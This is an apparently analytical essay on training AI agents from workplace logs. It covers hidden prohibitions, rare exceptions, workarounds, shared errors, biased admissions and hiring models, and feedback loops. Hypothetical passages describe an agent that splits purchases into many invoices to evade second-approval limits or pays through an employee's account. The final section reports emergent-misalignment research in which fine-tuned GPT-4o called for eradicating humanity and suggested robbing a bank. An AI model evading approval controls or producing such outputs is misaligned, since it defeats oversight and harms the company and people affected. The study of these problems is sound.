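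The study can't show how much of the disappointment came from missing know-how. Radiologists often disagreed with each other about the right answer, and the hospital's standards may have differed from the developers'. The managers also continued with three of the five tools. The chest x-ray tool only had to move urgent cases to the front of the queue, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumors was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement.

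### Things nobody does

Experts also know what not to do. Suppose the purchasing desk has never paid a supplier through an employee's personal bank account and has never paid anyone in Japanese yen. The company forbids payments through personal accounts, while yen payments have never come up because the company has no Japanese suppliers. Both kinds of payment appear in 0 of the 1,000 cases in the log.

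Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. The chance of a log containing no examples of an act is 1 if a rule forbids the act and everyone obeys, and also 1 if nobody ever needs the act. The log therefore leaves an analyst as uncertain as before. It would be more informative if the act had often been tempting. Suppose using a personal account would have saved time on 1 purchase in 100, and staff would have used one every time unless something stopped them. If nothing had stopped them, the chance of finding no examples in 1,000 purchases would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the analyst could be confident that something was stopping them. But the log doesn't record how often the act was tempting, so the analyst would have to ask someone who knows the work.

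A model that imitates the staff will give both acts a probability near zero, so it will usually obey the prohibition even if nobody has stated it. This advantage of copying people matters less once the agent has options the staff never had, or a target such as paying suppliers faster. The developers then have to decide how it should treat actions that don't appear in the log. An agent that avoids them all can't pay the company's first Japanese supplier, but if it is free to try them, it might send money through Ana's personal account.

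Some prohibitions leave traces, such as a rejected request or an emailed "we can't do that". A general-purpose model will also have learned from public text that paying through an employee's account looks suspicious. It is less likely to have learned local prohibitions, such as a ban on ordering from a firm that the company is suing. If the purchasing software blocks those orders, the staff may not know the rule either, and an agent that can order by email could be the first to break it. The company would have to get the rule from its lawyers or from whoever set up the software.

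### One purchase in 2,000

Rare exceptions are a different problem, because a longer log would eventually contain them. Suppose that the head of the desk knows the following rule: if a supplier changes its bank details after approval but before payment, hold the payment and call the number on the original contract. The rule protects against fraudsters who pose as suppliers. Suppose also that such a change occurs in 1 purchase in 2,000, independently of the others. The chance that a log of 1,000 purchases contains no example is

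> (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61 percent. The table gives the chances for longer logs as well.

| Purchases in the log | Chance of no example | Chance of one example or none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 6,000 | 5% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 4% |

A single example might not help much, since the log would show only a payment that took two days longer than usual. Real exceptions also tend to cluster, since a fraudster who tries one supplier's name may try several in the same week. At the same average rate of exceptions, clustering makes a given log more likely to have no examples.

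A desk probably has many such rules. If it had 20 exceptions, each arising once in 2,000 purchases, about 1 purchase in 100 would involve one. A log of 1,000 purchases would contain about 10 of these cases, but on average 12 of the 20 exceptions would not appear in it. A model could therefore handle 99 percent of purchases correctly and have learned fewer than half of the exceptions.

The head of the desk can state the rule about bank details in one sentence. Someone who has handled 10,000 purchases has almost certainly seen a case, and might have heard about others from colleagues. But the expert has to remember it during the interview, and the trauma surgeons left out nearly 70 percent of their decision steps when nobody prompted them. If the head of the desk also had a 70 percent chance of forgetting the rule, the interview would be more likely to miss it than the log would, at 61 percent.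 If the two sources missed things independently, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.61 × 0.7, or about 43 percent. The surgeons' figure is for steps in a single procedure and might not apply to rare events. People may forget those more easily, or remember them for years if they were alarming enough.

### A test of limits and exceptions

When an expert does explain a rule, an AI system still has to learn it correctly. Garg and colleagues built ShowTellArena to test whether AI products do. It has 50 business tasks, each with a recorded demonstration and a spoken explanation, and a total of 502 questions. Each product receives the lesson through its own teaching feature and then answers questions about it.

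In one task, an employee handles refund requests. Customers can return items within 30 days of delivery, and the employee can approve refunds of up to £50 but has to send larger ones to the finance department. Neither limit applies if an item arrived damaged. One question covers a £41 return exactly 30 days after delivery and a £50 return after five days, both of which the employee can approve. Another covers a £74 item that arrived cracked more than 30 days ago. The quiz also includes a faulty plan for automating the work, and the product has to find mistakes such as sending a refund of exactly £50 to finance.

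Most of this would be unclear from a log of the same work without the explanation. If the employee approved a £45 refund and sent a £60 one to finance, the limit could be anywhere in between, and only a refund of exactly £50 would show whether the employee approves that amount or sends it to finance. A late refund for a cracked item could look like an error.

In a pilot, Garg and colleagues compared three products on the 28 tasks that all of them had attempted. Their own product, Brackett, averaged 83.8 percent, OpenAI's Record & Replay 55.4 percent and Claude's teaching feature 16.7 percent. Claude's score mostly reflects unfinished attempts. Only 12 of its 56 attempts received a grade, and the other 44 counted as zero. The 12 graded attempts must have averaged about 78 percent, though they may have been on easier tasks.

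Garg and colleagues say that the scores are not a ranking. They have a commercial interest in the result, and they left out some incomplete attempts by OpenAI's product while counting Claude's as zero. People graded some answers and language models graded others, and the records don't always show which version of a product took the quiz. They also haven't checked how many questions someone could answer without seeing the lesson. The pilot didn't test the products on the same demonstrations with the sound off, which would have shown how much the products learned from the explanations and how much from the recorded actions.

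## Norms and workarounds: what is usual and what is allowed

A log may contain no evidence of a prohibition that everyone obeys. It can also contain hundreds of records of a workaround without showing whether the company forbids it, tolerates it or would gladly adopt it.

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), the psychologists Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren distinguished descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people think one ought to do. The two often agree but can conflict. In a later experiment at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, Cialdini and colleagues left marked pieces of fossilized wood along the paths and varied the signs. Visitors stole about 8 percent of the pieces when they read that many earlier visitors had taken wood, and under 2 percent when they read a request not to take any. A model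 trained by imitation is like the first group of visitors because it gets information only about what earlier people did.

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön made a related distinction in *Theory in Practice* (1974) between people's espoused theory, which is how they say they act, and their theory-in-use, which is what actually guides them. People may not notice that the two differ. Organizations also have both. The purchasing desk might say that nobody can spend more than $10,000 alone, but in practice allow it when the second approver is out and the order is urgent. A manual gives the espoused theory, and an interview may do the same. A log has the advantage of giving evidence of the theory-in-use, though someone still has to infer the principle from the actions.

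Logs leave out injunctive norms because people mostly express them in their reactions to what others do. If Ben thinks Ana should have waited for Chloe, he might say so at lunch, or say nothing because Ana has worked there longer. The log would contain the same rows for the purchase whether he objected, kept quiet, or approved.

What people expect of each other can also differ from good practice. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* quotes a junior doctor in intensive care who had put in central lines (tubes into a large vein) wearing "just a pair of gloves". The consultant in charge did it that way and would not allow any other, so under that consultant the practice was both usual and required, whatever the guidelines recommended. Those procedures would give a model very consistent training data.

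### What workarounds are for

Some workarounds keep the work safe, or make it possible at all. Julian Orr's *Talking About Machines* (1996) describes copier technicians whose manuals took them through fixed sequences of tests and repairs but explained little about why. In one case, a machine's error codes didn't fit any fault in the manual, so a technician and a specialist kept running tests and trading war stories until they had an explanation that fit. They departed from the prescribed procedure to get the copier working, which was what the company wanted.

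*Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in a Dutch hospital. Nurses score new patients for malnutrition from 0 to 7 and are supposed to book a dietician for scores of 3 or more, but they sometimes booked one for patients who scored lower. The nurses explained that a patient who has trouble swallowing and needs tube feeding may get a low score and still benefit from a dietician.

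Other workarounds mainly save effort. Nurses in the same hospital were supposed to enter patients' vital signs in the computer right after measuring them, before the doctor's visit. Many wrote the numbers on paper and typed them in later, because they were rushed and there weren't enough portable computers. The nurses took the measurements on time, but anyone who checked the computer before they were entered would not have found them.

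A workaround can also evade a safeguard. In an emergency, nurses at the hospital could enter a one-time order for a drug that no physician had prescribed. They also did this in non-emergencies when the physician was at home, in the operating room or unwilling to enter the prescription. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study in which nurses avoided their duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

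These purposes overlap, and it is rarely possible to tell them apart from the log. A one-time order for morphine looks the same whether the patient was in sudden, severe pain or the physician didn't want to be bothered. Beerepoot and colleagues could only flag wards that used such orders unusually often. They learned the reasons from a survey that six nurses answered.

### Barcodes on the doorjamb

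Hospitals introduced barcode scanning to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and the computer checks them against the order. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals through observation, interviews, staff meetings and computer logs (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including dead batteries, torn labels, and wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed.

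In one workaround, nurses gave a drug without scanning the patient. Sometimes the wristband was unreadable, so the nurse could not have followed the procedure. Sometimes the patient was asleep and the nurse didn't want to wake them. In another workaround, staff printed extra copies of patients' barcodes and put them on doorjambs, in supply rooms, or on rings on their belts. Scanning a copy on a doorjamb is quicker than reaching for a wristband, but it doesn't confirm that the right person is in the bed.

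When a nurse skipped a scan or went ahead despite a warning, the barcode system logged an override and asked for a reason. Koppel and colleagues counted 31,772 overrides with a usable reason among 307,698 recorded doses, or 10.3 percent. But scanning a patient's barcode posted on a doorjamb produced the same entry as scanning the wristband. An analyst who treated overrides as the risky cases would flag a nurse whose patient had a chewed wristband and miss one who scanned copies of patients' barcodes kept on a ring. A model trained only on doses without overrides would learn from the second nurse's doses.

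Direct observation can find more workarounds than logs do. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*, a review, reports that van der Veen and colleagues observed 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses with barcode systems and saw at least one workaround in 62.7 percent of those doses. The two percentages come from different hospitals and count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure what the logs missed. The higher figure combines many kinds of workaround, any one of which may have been fairly rare, but most doses in those hospitals still departed from the prescribed procedure in some way.

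### Splitting purchases

In *Business Process Workarounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer (2013) examined two years of logs from purchasing processes at three organizations. Employees had described six types of workaround in earlier interviews, and Outmazgin and Soffer asked which of these they could detect in a log.

| Workaround | Example | Visible in a log? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing steps | Ordering first and starting the approval process later | Yes |
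| Changing data after a decision | Correcting a false amount once the request has passed | Yes, if the analyst knows which data the decision used |
| Doing someone else's job | Choosing the supplier before purchasing staff see the request | Yes, given a list of who may do what |
| Reporting work afterwards | Ordering before the manager approves and recording it later | Sometimes, from odd timing |
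| Creating a fictitious case | Registering a candidate who has not applied, to book an interview | No, unless the analyst knows the code staff use |
| Choosing a case that fits an easier path | Splitting a large request into small ones | No, unless the analyst knows what to look for |

Outmazgin and Soffer found that staff appeared to have bypassed steps in 5.1 percent of purchase requests at an academic organization, and in 75.3 percent of 21,289 requests at a company that imports medical equipment. A model trained on the importer's requests would learn mostly from cases that departed from the official process. Some of these cases may not have been workarounds, since Outmazgin and Soffer could not tell from the logs what anyone intended.

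They couldn't count split purchases, because each part is a legitimate case. The invented purchasing desk shows how much a log can hide. Suppose the staff never skip a second approval outright. For 60 of the 100 large purchases, they ask the supplier to send two invoices for half the amount each, and Ben alone approves both. For the other 40, they get a second approval as the policy requires. All the large purchases are under $20,000, so every half is under $10,000. The desk now has 900 invoices for small purchases, 40 for undivided large ones and 120 for halves, or 1,060 in total.

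| | Grouped by invoice | Grouped by purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the log | 1,060 | 1,000 |
| Cases above $10,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Of those, cases with a second approval | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent compliance | 100% | 40% |

Grouping the invoices by supplier and week would put the halves of a split purchase together, but two invoices from one supplier in the same week might also be two separate purchases. The amounts may not help much either, because the halves fall anywhere between $5,000 and $10,000 and don't cluster just below the limit.

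The grouping also affects what a model learns. A model that only decides whether an invoice needs a second approval would learn the policy perfectly from the invoices, since all 40 above $10,000 have a second approval and none of the other 1,020 do. It would require a second approval for a $14,000 purchase billed as one invoice, which is better than what the staff did. But if Ana still arranged the billing, she could split the purchase into two $7,000 invoices, and the model would not require a second approval for either.

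Suppose the company groups the log by purchase and trains a model to do Ana's job, including the billing. If the model's inputs don't distinguish one large purchase from another, it will estimate a 60 percent chance that each one is split. Sampling from that estimate would split about 60 of the next 100 large purchases, but always taking the most probable action would split all 100. Second approvals would then fall from 40 to none, and every invoice would still pass the company's check. As with the Friday approvals, the version that breaks the policy most would also match the staff's past decisions best, at 60 percent compared with 52 percent for sampling.

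The model would learn one habit from all of those 60 splits, although Ana could have had quite different reasons for them. Perhaps in 25 cases Chloe was away and a factory was waiting for a part, in another 34 Ana wanted to save the hour that a second approval takes, and in the last the supplier was her cousin. The company would probably forgive the first 25, complain about the next 34 and investigate the last.

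### Searching for workarounds with SWORD

The Semi-automated WORkaround Detection (SWORD) framework is an attempt to find workarounds without knowing in advance what they are. Van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues (2022), in *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, assembled 22 patterns that might indicate a workaround. They took 16 from the process mining literature and added six after studying 81 workarounds from Dutch healthcare organizations. Eight patterns concern the order and frequency of activities, such as a step that someone repeats immediately. Three concern data, such as a value that changes unexpectedly. Five concern the people involved, such as one person carrying out two steps that different people should do. Six concern time, such as a long delay between an event and its entry in the system.

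For most patterns, the software calculates how unusual each case is:

> z = (x − mean) / SD

Here x is the case's value, such as its length in hours, and SD is the standard deviation across the cases. A case with a z of 3 is three standard deviations above the average. The software ranks the cases, and an expert looks at the most extreme ones and explains what happened.

The SWORD team tested this on one week of records from two departments of a university hospital in Utrecht, covering 341 emergency room visits and 31 stays on a ward for stroke and similar conditions. The records were good enough to check for nine of the patterns. One doctor from each department reviewed the results in an interview of about 90 minutes. The doctors recognized seven types of workaround in the emergency room and four on the ward.

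One emergency room visit had apparently lasted more than three days, though patients always leave within 24 hours. The system would not discharge a patient until staff had entered certain checks, including some irrelevant to the illness. On busy days, staff sent the patient home, moved the record to a field for patients who were elsewhere in the hospital, marked it "Administrative", and did the paperwork later. In other cases, no nurse had seen the patient, sometimes because the patient had never been in the emergency room. New patients were hard to register anywhere else on a weekend, so staff admitted them to the emergency room on paper to get a patient number, then sent them straight to a ward.

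Software could not have worked this out from the timestamps, because a very long visit could also be a typing error or a patient nobody could place. The person's intention matters too. If a nurse prescribes a drug without a doctor because there is no time to wait, that is a workaround. Forgetting the prescription is a mistake, and favoring a drug for money is fraud. The log doesn't contain the intention, so a person has to confirm each case. Even the doctors found this harder when a case involved only nurses, and interviewing nurses as well would probably have revealed more workarounds.

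The hospital test reported what the patterns found but gave no clear rate of false alarms. *Forging the LongSWORD*, by Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, adds two patterns and provides a rate from two German companies. At a manufacturer of pressure-relief equipment, 15 patterns flagged something, and company experts rejected the findings from eight of them. In a fuel company's purchasing process, six patterns flagged something, and experts rejected the findings from five. In total, 13 of the 21 sets of findings, or 62 percent, were false alarms. Many came from rare cases that the company handled as intended, and others came from test data left in the live system.

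That rate is tolerable for a tool that suggests interview questions. It would be a poor basis for automatically deleting cases from a training set, because many of the deleted cases would be legitimate exceptions, which are already rare in a log. But experts may not have to review every case. In *Whetting the SWORD* (2024), a simple model combined the patterns and learned from an expert's verdicts on 10 to 15 hospital cases. It reached an F1 score of about 0.75, where 1 means finding every workaround with no false alarms.

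A more basic problem is that these patterns detect what is unusual. A workaround that works well can spread until it is more common than the official procedure, as Van der Waal and colleagues note. This has happened at the purchasing desk, where the 100 large purchases have an average of 1.6 invoices and a standard deviation of 0.49. A split purchase has a z of (2 − 1.6)/0.49, or about 0.8. A purchase that followed the policy has a z of (1 − 1.6)/0.49, or about −1.2, so the compliant purchases look more unusual than the split ones. If the analyst compares all 1,000 purchases instead, the average is 1.06, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the split purchases stand out with a z of about 4. Whether the software finds the workaround therefore depends on which group the analyst chooses.

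Löhr and colleagues suggest watching how a process changes over time, which could reveal when a workaround became the usual practice. This requires records from before the change, and a company that began logging last year may have recorded only the workaround.

### When nobody sees a deviation any more

People can also stop noticing a deviation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. An O-ring seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed, and seven people died. Engineers had known before the launch that hot gas was eroding these seals. *Out of this world*, an article on what surgeons can learn from NASA, explains that they accepted the erosion because it had caused no immediate harm. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

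In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the engineers were mostly following NASA's rules. They analyzed the damage to the seals, judged the risk acceptable and signed the required forms, and each decision made the next one easier. This differs from a workaround because the engineers had gradually changed what they counted as a normal seal, whereas Ana knows she is getting around the policy when she splits a purchase.

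Labeling cases by outcome would not have solved the problem. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, so a model trained only on whether the crew came home would have classified erosion as harmless. At the purchasing desk, 60 split purchases would likewise look like good decisions until one turned out to be fraud.

Interviews may fail here too, because people don't mention a departure from a standard once it no longer seems like one. A hospital employee in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* described a clinician who had arrived to find the hospital's process for requesting blood for transfusion looser than elsewhere. After a while, the clinician said, "you just accept" that this is how it works. A new employee may therefore be the best person to ask about a drifting standard, though a company would usually choose to interview someone with long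 experience. An old copy of the written policy could also help, since it records the standard people have drifted from.

### What changes when a machine copies a workaround

A person who uses a workaround usually also decides when to use it. Ana splits a purchase when Chloe is away and the goods are urgent, and perhaps only for suppliers she has known for years. If the log contains none of those conditions, a model can learn how to split a purchase but not when. It might then split a purchase that isn't urgent, from a new supplier, while Chloe is at her desk.

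People also tend to stop using a workaround when they no longer need it. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) used historical documents to trace how incidents in healthcare influenced the use of workarounds. Workers seemed to adopt a workaround because each of them needed it, not because one person discovered it and the group followed. If Chloe could approve purchases from her phone, Ana would have less reason to split them, but a model trained on last year's log would keep splitting them until someone retrained it or told it to stop. People can also keep a needless practice out of habit, as the clinician who got used to the blood process did. But a new employee can ask the reason for a practice, and Ana can notice that the reason no longer makes sense.

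An agent could also use this workaround far more than Ana does. Splitting takes Ana extra time, and she might worry about what the auditors would say if she did it too often, but an agent has little reason to hold back unless its developers give it one. If it generalized from splitting purchases in two to keeping every invoice within the limit, it could divide a $900,000 order into 90 invoices of $10,000 each, and none would need a second approval. Ana would be unlikely to try this, and Ben would surely notice if she did. The company might also turn the habit into an agent skill and install it in its other offices, including ones where the second approver is always in and nobody has ever split a purchase.

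One model is easier to correct than many clerks, though. Once the company knows about the workaround, it can change the model's instructions or add a check that groups invoices by supplier, and the correction applies in every office at once. Persuading 50 clerks to give up a convenient habit could take years. A good workaround would be just as easy to spread. Some nurses in Beerepoot and colleagues' study screened patients for malnutrition before formal admission, which saved the ward time and had no obvious drawback. The researchers suggested that the hospital could adopt the practice more widely. But *From automatic workaround detection to process improvement* warns that a workaround can show that a process needs fixing without being the right fix.

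### Working to rule

Labor disputes suggest that a company could disrupt its work by removing every workaround from the training data or training the agent only on the written policy. In a work-to-rule action, employees put pressure on an employer by doing exactly what the rules require and nothing more. In the summer of 1968, American air traffic controllers delayed large numbers of flights by keeping strictly to the official distances between aircraft. The political scientist James Scott describes a similar tactic in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which Paris taxi drivers all obey the traffic code exactly and bring the city's traffic to a halt. Scott concludes that formal rules depend on informal practices that the rules don't contain and often forbid.

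This is good evidence that an organization can depend on its staff's departures from the rules, but it doesn't show that any particular departure is necessary. People who work to rule want to cause delay, so they have a reason to choose the slowest reading of every instruction. The controllers' usual practice may also have been less safe than the rulebook. An agent given only the policy could cause similar delays without any motive to, because it has no information about which instructions experienced staff treat as flexible.

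Even closely regulated work needs some improvisation. *Compliance and initiative* (2024) describes a unit that makes radioactive drugs for medical use, where auditors check for departures from a written standard. To deal with leaks, operators added their own practices, such as tying a "knot" and making grooves in certain vials, and these became part of the daily routine. According to the study, audits can find a deviation without showing why the work differs from the written procedure. A machine trained only on the official procedure would lack the operators' remedies for leaks.

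The purchasing desk would face a milder version of the problem. In the earlier version of its log, 18 large purchases went out on Friday afternoons without a second approval because Chloe had left. An agent that never made an exception would hold all 18 until Monday. The wait might not matter for most of them, but if a factory needed one of the parts to keep running, a weekend's delay could cost more than the part. The company could accept that cost to guard against fraud. It could also name someone else to approve purchases on Friday afternoons, so that neither Ana nor the agent would need the workaround.

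## Errors: which are averaged away and which are learned

Workarounds are deliberate, but people also put wrong entries into a log without meaning to. Ana might make a random slip, picking the wrong accounting code because the phone rang, and would probably pick the right one the next day. If all the clerks use the same wrong code because they learned it from the same outdated sheet, the error is shared. If Ben asks more of suppliers with foreign-sounding names, his decisions are biased, whether or not he notices. Sometimes the staff do everything right and the software records it wrongly.

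### Random slips

A model can make fewer slips than the people it copies, much as Goldberg's formulas judged patients slightly better than his clinicians did. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on records of online chess games between players rated 1000 or lower. When the model always chose its most probable move, its rating was about 1500. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder differently, so the most probable move works like a majority vote among them. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

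The model lost this advantage when it sampled its moves at the ordinary temperature. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model that samples from the players' combined record can't do better on average than the best player, if every player is equally likely to have supplied any given example. The vote also helps only when players disagree. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, probably because those players' moves were less varied.

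Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about made-up facts. Each expert had 20 percent of the facts right. A model trained on text from 100 experts got more than 80 percent right when it gave its most probable answer. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. But the researchers made each expert's mistakes independent of the others', and they note that real people often share misconceptions.

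### A shared error at the purchasing desk

Suppose the clerks give each of the 1,000 purchases an accounting code. They miscode all 150 foreign purchases because their instruction sheet is out of date. They also miscode 34 of the other 850, or 4 percent, through random slips unrelated to the kind of purchase. That leaves 816 purchases coded correctly, or 81.6 percent.

A model that learns the usual code for each kind of purchase will get all 850 domestic purchases right and all 150 foreign ones wrong. It agrees with the log on 816 domestic purchases and 150 foreign ones, or 96.6 percent of the total. The table compares this model with some alternatives.

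| Who chooses the code | Agreement with the log | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | | 81.6% |
| Model that samples | About 93% | 81.6% |
| Model that takes the most probable code | 96.6% | 85.0% |
| Model that is always right | 81.6% | 100% |

The model that picks the most probable code is more accurate than the clerks whose log it learned from, but it repeats their shared error of miscoding foreign purchases every time. Because the log is also the test, every foreign purchase a perfect model coded correctly would count as a mistake, and that model would get the lowest score.

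The result changes if some clerks know better. Suppose Chloe once worked for an importer, codes foreign purchases correctly, and handled 60 of the 150. The staff would now be right on 87.6 percent of all purchases. A model that doesn't know who coded each purchase would still follow the majority and do worse than the staff, at 85 percent. But if Chloe had handled 90 of the foreign purchases, the same model would learn the right code for foreign purchases and make no mistakes. Abreu and colleagues similarly found in a simulation that models could outperform every expert if the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

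The company could find the error by having someone who doesn't share it check only a few purchases. A random sample of 20 has only about a 4 percent chance (0.85²⁰) of including no foreign purchases. An auditor who learned from the same sheet would miss the error and approve all 20.

### Faults in the recording

*A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen, 2025) describes logs with missing, incorrect, imprecise or irrelevant data. Causes include clocks that disagree, timestamps that are too coarse, and software that filters or combines events. If these faults are scattered, training may average them away, as it may a clerk's occasional mistakes. If a fault is consistent, the model may learn it because it looks like a habit of the people doing the work.

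Ana sent the order for purchase 413 less than 20 minutes after the two approvals. If the approval software's clock had been 20 minutes fast, the log would show both approvals arriving just after the order, and the same for purchase 412. A model trained on enough such rows could learn to send orders before getting approval, even though nobody at the desk had ever done that.

An analyst often can't tell from the log alone whether the software or the staff caused an oddity. In the manufacturer's records that Sommers and colleagues studied, an apparent departure from the process could be a timing fault, a worker doing two jobs at once, or a worker briefly covering for someone else. Checking each explanation took so much of the company's time that the researchers turned to simulated logs, in which they knew the cause of every deviation. Checking is easier at the purchasing desk, because someone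 can compare the clocks.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

Biased decisions are harder to correct, because the people who made them may regard them as good judgment. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applicants. The school received roughly 2,000 applications a year for 150 places, and assessors rejected about three-quarters without an interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen was an assessor and studied how he and his colleagues made their choices. He wanted to save time and to make the process fairer by removing inconsistencies between assessors.

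He adjusted the program until it closely matched them. In 1979, both the program and the assessors graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program used each applicant's surname and place of birth to classify them as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". It could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted an average of three points from women. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reported that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. It also pointed out that the program had reflected the bias already in the system rather than introducing a new one.

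The agreement test could not have exposed this bias. Sixty applicants are 3 percent of 2,000, so removing the penalties would have changed few decisions. Where the assessors shared the bias, each change would also have lowered the program's agreement score, just as correct codes for foreign purchases do at the purchasing desk.

When an internal review at the school questioned the use of names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Joe Collier, the lecturer who eventually exposed the program, writes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that a junior administrator named William Evans raised concerns about discrimination in 1984, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

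In November 1986, Collier happened to walk past Evans's office while Evans was using the program. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as a white man, which gave a score of 19, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37. Higher scores were worse, so the applicant would have been interviewed as a white man and rejected as a non-white woman. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties. Franglen came in during the conversation, and when Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop, he answered that it used to be worse.

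Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school tried to contact people it might have treated unfairly and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Other schools' assessors may well have been more biased, but they had no program that an investigator could open. Showing bias in human selection took much more work than at St George's, where Collier changed two entries for one applicant and the commission could read the penalties in the program. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* needed a national sample to reach a conclusion about a group. It followed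 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggested direct discrimination.

Copying the assessors therefore made their bias easier to prove, but it also applied that bias to every applicant for years. A company can still repeat Collier's test on a neural network by changing the name on an application and scoring it again, even though the network has no line of code that subtracts 15 points for a name. The test can miss a bias that depends on other details in the application.

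### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon had this problem with a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) that a team had been building it since 2014. The developers trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). The model marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favored verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured" (Reuters, quoted on the blog Super Punch).

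Amazon made the model neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure the model wouldn't find others. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017. Bias may not have been the only reason, since Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) says the technology was returning results "almost at random".

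### Missing outcomes

A developer might try to avoid copying biased decisions by training on results instead, such as students' exam results, but nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have done. The *British Medical Journal* editorial gives about 12 applicants for each of St George's 150 places. The school would therefore have exam results for about 8 percent of its applicants, and none for the people its program had wrongly screened out.

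The same thing happens when Ben turns away a supplier. If he is wrong about small foreign firms, the log has no deliveries from the good ones he rejected, so a model trained on deliveries can't learn that he was wrong. If he approved a few such firms and they performed well, their deliveries are some evidence of his error, but he may have chosen only the most promising ones.

The company could collect the missing evidence by placing small orders with a few randomly chosen suppliers that Ben would have rejected. Some of the orders would go badly, and the company would have to accept that to check his judgment. A medical school could similarly interview a few randomly chosen applicants it planned to reject, though an interview would reveal less than several years of exams.

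### When the model writes the next log

These problems can get worse once the model starts making decisions, because the company may use those decisions to train the next version. Suppose the model that picks the most probable code handles the next 1,000 purchases, of which 150 are again foreign. The new log contains 850 correct codes and 150 wrong ones, with no random slips. A model trained on this log can agree with it 100 percent of the time, up from 96.6 percent, while still coding the same 85 percent of purchases correctly.

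The loop can also erase evidence that some people knew the right code. In the version where Chloe coded 60 foreign purchases correctly, the first log contained a disagreement that an analyst might have investigated. If the model takes over all the coding, the next log will contain no such disagreement. If it takes over half of every clerk's work, the share of foreign purchases coded correctly falls from 40 percent to 20 percent.

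Rejections can reinforce themselves too. If a model treats a lack of past orders as a sign of risk, a supplier it rejects this year will still have no orders next year, and that will count against the supplier again.

After the program at St George's took over initial screening, the assessors no longer graded every applicant themselves. Even if they had become fairer, the program would not have changed unless someone revised it. IEEE Spectrum describes the effect as replaying the old biases "in perpetuity". A company can limit this by labeling the entries that came from a model, leaving them out of the next training set, and having people decide some cases without seeing the model's answer.

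### Emergent misalignment

In these examples, a model repeats the errors it learns. Fine-tuning on narrowly flawed work can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls for the eradication of humanity.

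Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance had the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice on the same subjects caused none. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. This suggests that the training makes a model act like a character who would give such advice, but other researchers dispute this explanation.

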